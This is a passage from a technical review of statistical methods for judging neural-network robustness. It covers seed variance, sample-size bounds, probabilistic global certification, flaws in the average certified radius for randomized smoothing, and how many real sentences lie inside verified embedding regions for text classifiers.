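where V stands for variance. With only 50 images, the second term is large. At a share of 62%, independent luck on each image can produce a standard deviation of up to √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50), or 6.9 points, in each half. On MNIST a spread of more than 20 points between seeds dwarfs this. On Mars the spread is about as large as the luck, so a weak correlation is just what one would expect.

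The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the Mars spread would remain if luck on individual images were removed. The last column is calculated from Le and Cao's figures.

| Radius (Mars) | Correlation between halves | Measured deviation | Estimated seed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 83.4% | 6.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 0.0005 | 41.6% | 4.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 0.0006 | 31.1% | 5.9 points | 4.1 points |
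| 0.0007 | 45.5% | 6.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 0.0008 | 57.6% | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 0.0009 | 73.3% | 11.8 points | 10.9 points |

Even at the radius with the weakest correlation, the estimated seed effect is about four points. With 5,000 images per half, as in Jordan's test, the same seed effect would give a correlation of about 98%. The correlations are also imprecise because each is based on ten networks, and the 95% interval for the 31.1% correlation runs from about −40% to 79%. The Mars data therefore do not show that lucky seeds fail to generalise.

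The order of the images may also be a problem. In *Evaluating Terrain-Dependent Performance for Martian Frost Detection in Visible Satellite Observations* (2022), Doran, Diniega and colleagues describe an earlier frost collection from the same laboratory. They cut the tiles from about 200 large frames from seven sites, and warn that the data are "highly clustered". One full frame can yield 289 tiles. The dataset's online record, *Martian Frost in HiRISE Observations of Northern Mid-Latitude Craters* (2022), describes one file per frame containing all its tiles. If the newer collection has a similar order, Le and Cao's first 100 test images could come from one or two scenes. The halves could then differ in terrain or lighting, which would lower the correlation. Alternating the images, as Jordan did, would have reduced this risk.

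Location matters for the Mars images. When Doran and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on separate regions of Mars, it scored 99.4% on the training images and 92.0% on the test images. Two of the four terrain types were missing from the test set's frost images. Jordan found that training seeds produce real differences in accuracy when the test images come from a different distribution than the training images, so the seed could also affect robustness on the Mars images.

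Early stopping may also contribute to the spread. Le and Cao stopped training each network as soon as it reached the accuracy threshold, and Jordan's results show that seeds matter more after short training. Training all ten networks for the same, longer time would show whether the variation in robustness shrinks.

### Choosing the best seed

Le and Cao argue against training several networks and keeping the most robust one. They think this tunes the seed on the test set, and that a gain that comes from the choice of seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem.

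This objection is fair if a paper claims that a training method improves robustness, because reporting the best of ten seeds is then misleading, especially when the baseline had only one. But a developer who will deploy a single network has good reason to pick the most robust of ten, since a proof applies to that network however it was found. The developer then has to verify it on fresh images, because the score used to select it is likely to be too high.

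The correlations give an estimate of this bias. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten networks is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On Mars at a radius of 0.0006, this puts it about nine points above the mean on the 100 test images. Slightly less than half of the variance there comes from the seed, so the expected lead on new images of the same kind is about four points. On MNIST, the best network would keep almost all of its lead.

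### What 100 regions can support

If researchers draw n images at random and a share p of the regions verify, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 54% and n = 100, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. This covers only the uncertainty from sampling images for one network and excludes variation from the training seed.

For a claim about a training recipe, testing more seeds can therefore reduce the uncertainty more than testing more images. For the MNIST recipe at 0.007, testing one network on 10,000 images determines that network's share to within about a point, but that share may be 29 points or more from the recipe's average. Testing ten networks on 100 images each takes a tenth as many verifier calls. The seeds then contribute a standard error of 28.9/√10, or about 9 points, and the images contribute at most 5. The combined standard error is about 10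 points, a third of the uncertainty from the single network.

Comparisons between two networks become more precise when both face the same images. Let b be the number of images that only the first network verifies on, and c the number that only the second verifies on. The difference in their shares is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Images on which both networks verify or both fail affect the numerator only through n, so the error is smaller when the two networks agree on more images.

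Figures from Mao and colleagues show how much it can help to test two networks on the same images. They tried to verify a five-layer and a seven-layer network, both trained with IBP, on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Verification failed on 771 images for the five-layer network and 620 for the seven-layer one. The two networks shared 526 of these failures, compared with about 48 expected if the failures were independent. Only the seven-layer network verified on 245 images, and only the five-layer one on 94. The difference is 1.51 points, with a paired standard error of 0.18. If the two results were treated as separate samples, the standard error would be 0.36, and reducing it to 0.18 would take almost four times as many images.

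Pairing helps less when networks fail on different images. For two of the ordinary digit classifiers that Bosman and colleagues studied, the correlation between critical radii was below 0.2, so pairing would have helped little. A paired test also compares only two particular networks, so comparing training recipes still requires several seeds for each.

A special case arises when all n regions verify. The formula above then gives a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong, since a few failures may simply have missed the sample. Suppose the true failure rate is q. The probability that n random regions all verify is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

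q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 100 regions, the failure rate is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 regions with no failures.

All these formulas assume that the images are independent draws from the inputs of interest. If 100 Mars tiles came from five scenes, and all tiles in a scene behaved alike, the sample would effectively contain five images, and the bound on the failure rate would be 45% instead of 3%. The first 100 images in a file are a random sample only if someone has shuffled the file.

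### From sampled regions to the input distribution

Robustness proofs for regions around test images guarantee nothing about other regions. Statistical methods can extend these proofs to a weaker claim about all likely inputs, which allows for a small share of exceptions.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution violates a property. Plain sampling is too slow when violations are rare. If one input in ten billion violates the property, a billion random inputs will probably include no violations. The paper's method instead works in rounds, each of which keeps, say, the tenth of the samples closest to a violation and generates new samples from them. Ten such rounds reach a probability of one in ten billion. The result is still an estimate, and finding no violation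 does not prove that none exists.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, instead combine many local robustness checks into one claim about the whole input distribution. The method has four steps:

1. Draw N inputs independently from the distribution that the network will face.
2. For each input, record the network's confidence in its decision and the critical radius. A verifier or an attack supplies the radius.
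3. Choose a confidence level κ and a radius ρ, and check whether any sampled input has confidence of at least κ but a critical radius below ρ.
4. If there is none, conclude that such inputs are rare.

The conclusion in the last step is precise. Let η be the probability of a bad input that the method is allowed to miss, and let p_min be a minimum share of inputs with confidence of at least κ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample,

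Pr(critical radius < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < η / p_min.

The guarantee is only "probably" global because the sample may be unrepresentative, with probability up to δ, and only "approximately" global because a small share of confident inputs may still be fragile. It is limited to confident inputs because every useful classifier has decision boundaries, and inputs close to a boundary cannot be robust.

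The reasoning resembles the 3/n rule. If bad inputs had a total probability of at least η, a large enough sample would almost certainly include one. However, the 3/n rule applies to a single property chosen in advance, while Blohm and colleagues want a bound for every combination of κ and ρ at once. This requires a larger sample:

N ≥ (2 / (η ln 2)) × (ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2N) − ln(1 − e^(−Nη/8))).

N appears on both sides, so a computer has to find the smallest value that works. Neither the number of pixels nor the size of the network appears, because the method uses only two numbers per input. The table gives the sample sizes for δ = 1%.

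| Tool for the local check | η | p_min | Inputs needed | Bound on fragile confident inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, an attack | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 989,534 | 1% |
| auto_LiRPA, an incomplete verifier | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 31,635 | 5% |
| Marabou, a complete verifier | 0.0036 | 0.05 | 21,294 | 7.2% |

If a single combination of κ and ρ were fixed in advance, about 2,100 inputs would be enough to establish the same η as in the auto_LiRPA row. The other 29,500 are needed to allow κ and ρ to be chosen after seeing the results. A user can then take a new input, read off the network's confidence, and look up the smallest critical radius among sampled inputs with at least that confidence.

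The table contains two kinds of bounds. auto_LiRPA and Marabou prove that the decision stays the same up to some radius. PGD only searches for counterexamples, so the true critical radius may be smaller than the one it reports. The million-input guarantee therefore covers what this attack would find on new inputs, and a stronger attack might find counterexamples at smaller radii.

The method also depends on having independent samples from the real input distribution, which Blohm and colleagues could only imitate by adding random noise to images held out from training. The held-out sets contained 12,000 images for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10, so a sample of 989,534 includes roughly 80 to 100 noisy copies of each image. The sample is therefore much better evidence about variations on those images than about images unlike them.

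Blohm and colleagues prove what happens if the sampled distribution differs from the real one. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The bound then becomes

(η + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

For the PGD settings, a difference of only 0.1% raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a 0.5% difference pushes it above 100%, where it is uninformative. The auto_LiRPA settings are less sensitive, but a 1% difference still raises the bound from 5% to 31%.

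In practice the results were better than this worst case. Blohm and colleagues ran 230 trials on 40 networks and compared each guarantee with the 10,000 images of the standard test set. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 trials, including 78 of the 80 that used auto_LiRPA. Most of the 19 violations came from a few combinations of network and held-out data, and that data may have represented the test images poorly. The largest network had more than nine million parameters, far too many for exact global verification. PGD trials on it averaged between 39 minutes and about five hours, depending on how the network was trained.

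## Randomized smoothing: how an average over inputs rewards the easy ones

Verifiers prove robustness by analysing a network's internal calculations, which becomes impractical for very large networks. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. It gives each input a certified radius, and researchers often summarise the results with the average certified radius. This average depends heavily on the inputs that the network already handles well, and under some settings a classifier that ignores its input can get the highest average.

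### From noisy copies to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It turns an existing network, the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier's decision is the label that the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the input. The noise changes each number in the input by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Certifying one image takes four steps:

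1. Make 100 noisy copies, run the base classifier on them and note the most common label, A.
2. Make 100,000 new copies and count how many the base classifier labels A.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on p_A, the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy A. The bound may be too high with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

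Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It is 0 at p = 0.5 and 2.33 at p = 0.99. If σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies A, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius is about 1.15.

The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the region is a ball instead of a box. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness steps in one pixel or 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels.

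The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d. The calculation uses nothing about the base classifier except p_A, so it has to allow for the most fragile classifier with that p_A. Cohen and colleagues proved that this is a classifier whose decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. After the change, it labels a noisy copy A with probability

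Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so A remains the most common label.

Unlike a verifier's proof, the certificate holds only with confidence 1 − α. At α = 0.001, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be false on average. Some papers use a much higher failure probability. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a faster version of the method, sets it to 25% in its main comparison. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network, so the deployed system also has to take a vote over noisy copies of each input.

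The number of copies, N, limits the radius. Even if all N copies get label A, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/N), because with a smaller p_A the probability of that result would be below α. With 100,000 copies the bound is 0.99993, so no input can get a radius above 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is there.

Researchers calculate the average certified radius by averaging the radii of all test inputs, counting wrong decisions and abstentions as zero. The result equals the area under the curve that plots the verified share of inputs against the radius.

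### A classifier that ignores its input

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average certified radius if N is large enough. Suppose there are K classes and the classifier always picks the most common one. It is then right on at least 1/K of the inputs. Noise never changes its answer, so each of those inputs gets the largest possible radius, and the average is at least

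(σ/K) × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ grows without limit. To exceed an average of M, it is enough that

N > ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ).

The paper's appendix prints this fraction upside down, but the theorem still holds.

Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one for which p_A is 0.9 on every input and the most common label is always correct. Their example has two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The last row of the table applies the same formulas to the usual number of copies.

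| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Classifier with p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The classifiers' ranking changes twice between 50 and 200 copies, although neither classifier changes. With 50 copies, the lower bound is 0.87 if all 50 match but only about 0.71 if 45 match. More copies raise both bounds. The constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies because its radius keeps growing, while the radius of the 0.9 classifier can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28.

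The constant classifier's certificates are all true, since its decision never changes. The average is misleading because it adds up radii that matter in different situations. With 100,000 copies, the 0.9 classifier has a verified share of 100% at a radius of 1, and the constant classifier has 50%. At a radius of 2, the 0.9 classifier's share is zero and the constant classifier's is still 50%. The 0.9 classifier is clearly better against an attacker who can change the input by at most 1, even though its average radius is a third lower.

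With more classes, the theorem has little effect at realistic numbers of copies. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, guaranteeing an average above 1 at σ = 1 would take about 9 × 10²³ copies per input. With 100,000 copies, a constant classifier averages 0.38, while the weakest trained network that Sun and colleagues tested at that noise level averages 0.534.

Researchers also choose σ. Noise does not change the output of a constant classifier, so its average certified radius rises in proportion to σ and would be 0.88 at σ = 2.3. That is higher than the average for any CIFAR-10 network in the paper, where σ goes up to 1. For real networks, too much noise destroys the information in the image, and *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that their average rises with σ at first and then falls. Comparing averages only at the same σ prevents a constant classifier from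 scoring higher simply by using more noise.

### How much each input counts

The average can also mislead when every classifier is a serious one, because the radius does not rise evenly with p_A. From here on, p_A means the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the correct label. The slope of the radius is

σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The slope is 2.5σ just above p_A = 0.5, 38σ at 0.99 and about 2,500σ at 0.9999. The same small improvement in p_A therefore adds about a thousand times as much radius at 0.9999 as just above one half.

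In a hypothetical example, two images each have 100,000 noisy copies. Training raises p_A for the first image from 0.99 to 0.999, which corrects the label on about 900 copies. After the allowance for sampling error, its radius grows from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. For the second, training raises p_A from 0 to 0.76, which corrects about 76,000 copies and changes the decision from wrong to right. Its radius grows from zero to about 0.7σ, so both improvements add about the same amount to the average.

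An improvement from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. This is partly due to a simplification in the standard formula, which assumes that all the incorrect copies could share one label. Cohen and colleagues also proved a version that uses the probability of the runner-up label, p_B:

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If p_A is 0.4 and no other label is above 0.2, this gives a radius of 0.29σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this version helps most when σ is large, because the copies then spread over more labels.

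The uneven slope reflects a real difference in robustness, since an image with a radius of 3.0σ withstands larger changes than one with a radius of 2.3σ. But averaging gives every unit of radius equal weight. If no realistic attack exceeds 2σ, the growth from 2.3σ to 3.0σ has no practical benefit, while the other image goes from misclassified to robust against small changes. Sun and colleagues also point out that raising p_A is not necessarily easier when it is already high. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 means removing nine-tenths of the remaining errors.

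### What leading training methods gained and lost

Sun and colleagues compared five leading training methods with Gaussian training, which simply trains the network on noisy images. Of the five newer methods, SmoothAdv also trains on adversarial images, Consistency penalises networks that label noisy copies of an image differently, and CAT-RS treats easy and hard images differently. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The verified share at radius 0 includes every image that the smoothed classifier gets right without abstaining.

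| Training method | Average certified radius | Share at radius 0 | Share at 0.5 | Share at 1.0 | Share at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% |
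| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |

All five newer methods have a higher average certified radius than Gaussian training but a lower share at radius 0. CAT-RS raises the average by 35% but loses 6.4 points at radius 0. At σ = 1, the five methods lose 5.8 to 12 points at radius 0. The losses come from hard images. Sun and colleagues plotted p_A for every test image and found that the newer methods had more images near 1 and more near 0. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They warn that a face recognition system could have a high average certified radius while consistently failing to learn some difficult faces.

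They also measured how strongly each image influences the network's parameters during training. The average influence of an easy image (p_A above 0.5) was 0.45 times that of a hard one with Gaussian training and 4.28 times with CAT-RS.

Sun and colleagues conclude that this average has biased the development of training methods. Their measurements show that methods with a high average do worse on hard images, but they don't show that researchers designed the methods that way because of the average. A researcher who wanted robustness at large radii for its own sake might have accepted the same trade-off. The large gains at a radius of 1.5 are real, and Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made progress.

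Their literature survey is better evidence of the average's influence. They found 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that proposed general smoothing methods and used Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure. Ten of these customised the network and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those ten based the claim on the average certified radius without improving the verified share at every radius.

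### A record average with fewer training images

If the average mostly rewards easy inputs, a training method that deliberately neglects the hard ones should do well on it. Sun and colleagues tested this by making three changes to Gaussian training on CIFAR-10:

- After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the data, they permanently discarded every training image with p_A below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. This left 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.
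- They showed the network the remaining images more often if their estimated radius was larger.
- When the network classified a noisy copy correctly, they searched for noise of the same overall size that would fool it, and trained on that instead.

The resulting networks had average certified radii of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the previous best. Only the lead at σ = 1 is convincing. At σ = 0.25, the new method averaged 0.5613 over three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0022, which is a tie with CAT-RS. On ImageNet, the new method achieved 85% to 97% of the best rival's gain over Gaussian training.

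Discarding hard images did not set a record on its own. It raised the average certified radius from 0.486 to 0.515 at σ = 0.25 and from 0.534 to 0.665 at σ = 1, both well below CAT-RS. At σ = 0.25, it barely changed the share of images certified at radius 0, which fell from 81.3% to 81.2%, and it raised the share at radius 0.75 from 32.4% to 36.8%. At the same noise level, searching for noise that fools the network, used alone, lowered the share at radius 0 more, to 76.7%. At σ = 1, discarding hard images lowered the share at radius 0 from 51.5% to 46.8%.

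The experiment therefore shows that a method can match or beat the best averages even if it drops up to 42% of its training images before training is half over. The resulting networks are not necessarily worse than their rivals, since at σ = 0.25 the new network had a slightly higher verified share than CAT-RS at every radius tested.

### Reporting the distribution of p_A

Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using the average certified radius and report the distribution of p_A instead. This distribution is the share of test images with p_A of at least p, for every p between 0.5 and 1. One network counts as better than another only if its share is higher at every p. In the two-class example, the constant classifier has a share of 50% at every p, while the 0.9 classifier has a share of 100% up to p = 0.9 and zero above it, so neither counts as better.

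At a fixed σ, each p_A corresponds to one radius, so the plot contains much the same information as a curve of verified share against radius or the distributions of critical radii for digit classifiers. Its advantage is that, if researchers estimate p_A from many copies, the number of copies and the confidence level no longer affect the comparison.

A user can also convert the plot to other settings without running the network again. Suppose a small device can process only 100 copies per image, and the user wants 99% confidence and a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1. An image then needs a p_A of at least 0.81. For Sun and colleagues' own network, 31.6% of test images reach that level. The verified share at the same radius is 36.5% with the usual 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence.

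*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) writes the average certified radius as an integral over this distribution, weighting each radius by how common its value of p_A is. The distribution can't be recovered from the average, since very different distributions can have the same average.

The drawback is that many comparisons have no overall winner. At σ = 0.5, Gaussian training is best for p between 0.5 and about 0.65, while Sun and colleagues' network is the worst for p below 0.75 despite having the highest average. Some pairs do have a clear order. At σ = 0.25, for instance, CAT-RS beats both Consistency and SmoothAdv at every p.

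The distribution also does not allow a fair comparison between networks that use different σ, because the same p_A then gives different radii. For that case, Sun and colleagues suggest choosing a radius and reporting the best verified share that a training method achieves there with any σ. In their CIFAR-10 results, Gaussian training is best at radius 0, with 81.3% at σ = 0.25. Their own method is best at radii of 0.5, 1 and 2, with 59.3%, 38.9% and 20.6%, each with a different σ. This helps someone who knows which radius matters, but no single network achieves all four shares.

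### Use of the average since the critique

The critique seems to have no published rebuttal, but researchers still use the average. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, claimed new best results in both verified share and average certified radius. The average has also spread beyond image classification. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025), which concerns databases of linked facts, divides it by σ to put models with different noise levels on one scale. This removes the advantage of simply adding noise, but the result still depends on the number of copies and gives most weight to easy inputs.

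In their next paper, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), three of the critique's four authors, Sun, Mao and Vechev, compare methods by the share of inputs verified at each radius instead of by the average. Their system chooses σ separately for each input, so it does reasonably well at both small and large radii. One version sends the inputs that need the most noise to a network from the critique. That network was trained to expose a flaw in the average, but they describe it as the best available at large radii.

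Park and colleagues come closer to the proposed alternative by reporting the distribution of radii as well as the verified share, and by looking separately at borderline images, those with a lower bound on p_A between 0.5 and 0.75. On CIFAR-10, a rival method had a higher verified share at radius 0 than theirs (72.8% against 70.3%), but 67.6% of all test images were borderline for the rival and only 16.1% for their method. At the σ they used, a borderline image has a radius below 0.17. Ranking by the share at radius 0 would therefore favour the rival, even though most of its certificates cover very small changes. This bias is the opposite of the one in the average certified radius, because the share at radius 0 gives no extra credit for large radii.

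In some applications, even the full distribution leaves out essential information. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that a certificate applies to the space in which the noise was added. For sound, that space could be the raw waveform or features calculated from it, and the same radius describes different changes to a recording in each. The paper recommends stating where the noise is added, how large the radius is relative to the signal, and what processing follows the noise.

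A constant classifier can also score well on the verified share. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this measure because wrong answers and abstentions count against it, so a classifier that always picks the majority class gets credit only where that answer is correct. But if 90% of the test traffic were harmless, a classifier that called everything harmless would score 90% at every radius up to the limit set by the number of copies, while detecting no attacks. Reporting the share separately for harmless traffic and attacks would reveal this failure.

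## Text classifiers: regions that verify but contain few real sentences

In the image examples, every point in a region is an image, even if no camera would produce it. Text is different because no sentence lies halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a robt?". A text classifier therefore often works in two steps. An embedding model turns the sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), ideally placing sentences with similar meanings close together. A smaller network then labels the vector. If the verifier analyses only the smaller network, the input region is a set of vectors, and most vectors near a sentence's vector don't correspond to any sentence.

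A verified region can contain no sentence except the one at its centre. Casadio, in *ANTONIO* (2023), argued that verifying such a region gives no more assurance than measuring the classifier's accuracy. The radii can be tiny. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a radius of 0.0001 was well below the average distance between the vectors for a word and the same word with a letter missing.

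### Cubes around sentences and boxes around rewordings

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how many real sentences such regions contain. The journal version appeared in the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* in 2025. They used two collections of questions that a chatbot should handle with care:

- R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 queries. The classifier has to recognise the 3,400 that ask, clearly or ambiguously, whether the user is talking to a machine.
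- The medical collection has 2,917 queries, of which 1,417 ask for medical information. The team built regions around 989 of these.

Each sentence became a vector of 30 numbers. The classifier was a small network with 128 hidden neurons and a test accuracy of about 94% on both collections.

The simplest regions are geometric, like the boxes and balls around images. Casadio and colleagues used cubes with radii of 0.005 and 0.05. They also drew one large box around all the sentences of a class and shrank it until it excluded every training sentence from the other class.

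Their semantic regions start instead from several altered versions of a sentence, which a program makes by, for example, swapping letters, deleting a word or rephrasing the whole sentence. The embedding model turns the original and the altered versions into vectors, and the region is the smallest box that contains them all. If the vectors were (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.7), the box would run from 0.2 to 0.3 in the first direction and from 0.4 to 0.7 in the second. The box is wider in directions where the alterations move the vector more. The team also rotated the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the data vary most, which makes the boxes tighter.

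Even these boxes are mostly empty. A sentence and six rewordings make seven points, which span at most six dimensions. The smallest convex shape around them therefore has no volume in 30 dimensions, and almost all of the box lies outside it.

### More proofs, fewer sentences

Casadio and colleagues report two measures. The first, which they call verifiability, is the verified share. The second, generalisability, is the fraction of a set of rewordings whose vectors fall inside the regions. If V is the set of those vectors and S₁, …, Sₗ are the regions, it is

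|V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₗ)| / |V|.

To calculate this second measure, called coverage below, the team generated 144,500 rewordings of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones. They ran an incomplete verifier, ERAN, and a complete one, Marabou. A dash means they did not report a result.

| Questions | Region | Average volume | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
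| Robot | cubes, radius 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Robot | cubes, radius 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot | boxes around word edits | 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Robot | one large box | 7.55 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00% | – | 50.91% |
| Medical | cubes, radius 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical | cubes, radius 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical | boxes around rephrasings | 2.01 × 10⁻²⁸ | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
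| Medical | one large box | 2.60 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00% | – | 37.13% |

For cubes with fixed centres, the trade-off is unavoidable. As with images, reducing the radius can never lower the true share, but it can remove sentences from the cubes and never add any. On the medical questions, reducing the radius from 0.05 to 0.005 raised ERAN's verified share from 5% to 98%, but the number of rewordings inside the cubes fell from 3,194 to 10. Reporting only the verified share would make the nearly empty cubes look best.

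### Volume and shape

Casadio and colleagues compared regions of similar volume to test whether the boxes around rewordings do better than the cubes because of their size or their shape. On the robot questions, the boxes around word edits have 1.28 times the average volume of the cubes with radius 0.05, but ERAN verified 1.80% of the boxes and none of the cubes. The boxes also contained more rewordings. On the medical questions, the boxes around rephrasings have about 200 times the volume of the cubes, and far more of them verified. They concluded that both volume and shape matter.

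A cube extends equally far in all 30 directions, including those in which rewording barely moves the vector. The classifier must also give the right label throughout the space this adds, although few sentences lie in it. A fitted box leaves out much of that space.

Volumes in 30 dimensions can be misleading because making a region 10% wider in every direction multiplies its volume by 17. The medical boxes have 200 times the volume of the cubes, but a cube only 19% wider would have the same volume as those boxes. Volume also does not show which directions are wide, and the classifier may be much more sensitive in some directions than in others.

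The measured benefit of shape also depends on the verifier. On the medical questions, the boxes lead the cubes by 45 points with ERAN but by only 24 with Marabou. Some of ERAN's gap therefore comes from its approximate bounds, which are especially loose on the cubes. The coverage comparison also favours the boxes, because the team built the word boxes from six kinds of edit and then measured coverage partly with new edits of the same kinds on the same sentences.

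The choice of shape can also change which network ranks first. The team trained one robot-question classifier to resist changes within the cubes and another to resist changes within the word boxes. With Marabou, the cube-trained network had the higher verified rate on the cubes (18.46% against 12.17%), and the box-trained network had the higher rate on the boxes (45.12% against 41.93%). Their test accuracies differed by only 0.13 points.

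The embedding model matters even more. In a later experiment, the team built boxes from the same medical rewordings with different embedding models and trained an ordinary classifier on each. Marabou verified 58.71% of the boxes with a small model based on BERT, but only 11.02% and 13.44% with two larger models based on GPT. The larger models spread the rewordings much further apart, which made their boxes bigger. However, *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) found that making the embedding space too compact shrinks the radius that can be verified, while the distances between related words stay about the same, so those words may end up outside the region.

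### How much do the verified regions cover?

The coverage figures in the table include all regions, whether or not they verify. The large box around the robot questions has the highest coverage but does not verify at all. Casadio and colleagues describe the 47.67% as the coverage of verified boxes, but ERAN verified only about 61 of the 3,400 boxes. Those 61 boxes must contain a much smaller share of the rewordings, unless the boxes overlap heavily.

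The later experiment counts only rewordings inside verified boxes. Its boxes combine character edits, word edits and rephrasings by the chatbot Vicuna, and the networks were trained to resist changes within them. With the best network, the verified boxes contained 21.65% of the robot rewordings and 70.6% of the medical ones.

The rewordings used to measure coverage seem to be largely the same ones the team used to build the boxes. The paper uses one symbol for both sets, and the medical numbers closely fit this explanation. The best network was verified on 73.47% of the medical boxes, and a similarity filter had removed about 4% of the rewordings before the team built the boxes. If each verified box contained only its own remaining rewordings, coverage would be 96.2% of 73.47%, or 70.7%, almost exactly the reported figure. If the two sets are largely the same, the coverage figure mostly repeats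 the verified share and gives little evidence about new sentences. Measuring coverage on questions written by people who had no part in building the boxes would be a better test.

### When the right answer changes inside the region

Enlarging a region to cover more sentences can also bring in sentences that should get a different label. If the classifier labels them correctly, its decision changes inside the region, so verification fails because of how the region was chosen. If the classifier gives them the same label as the rest, the region may verify, but the proof then certifies wrong labels for those sentences.

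Whether an edit belongs in the region depends on the task. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is *not* a robot is still asking about its identity, so Casadio and colleagues used negation to reword the robot questions. They didn't use it on the medical examples, because it would change "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee".

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes the problem with two distances. R_inv is the distance from a sentence's vector to the furthest edit in a stated list of edits that preserve its meaning. R_sig is the distance to the nearest edit in a list of those that change it. A ball of radius r contains every edit on the first list and none on the second only if

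R_inv ≤ r < R_sig.

If R_sig is smaller than R_inv, no ball around the sentence works, although another shape might. An embedding model that mapped every text to the same vector would be useless. Its R_inv would be zero, which looks perfectly stable, but its R_sig would also be zero.

Automatic rewording often changes a sentence's correct label. Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to judge 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For Vicuna's rephrasings of the robot questions, the annotators judged that 20% and 24% no longer deserved the original label. One question asked whether having feelings would make "you" a computer or a human, but the rephrasing asked about "it" and so no longer concerned the chatbot. These rates are rough because the annotators often disagreed about which sentences had changed label. But if each rephrasing independently had a 20% chance of changing the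 label, a box built from five of them would have a 67% chance of containing at least one sentence whose label had changed.

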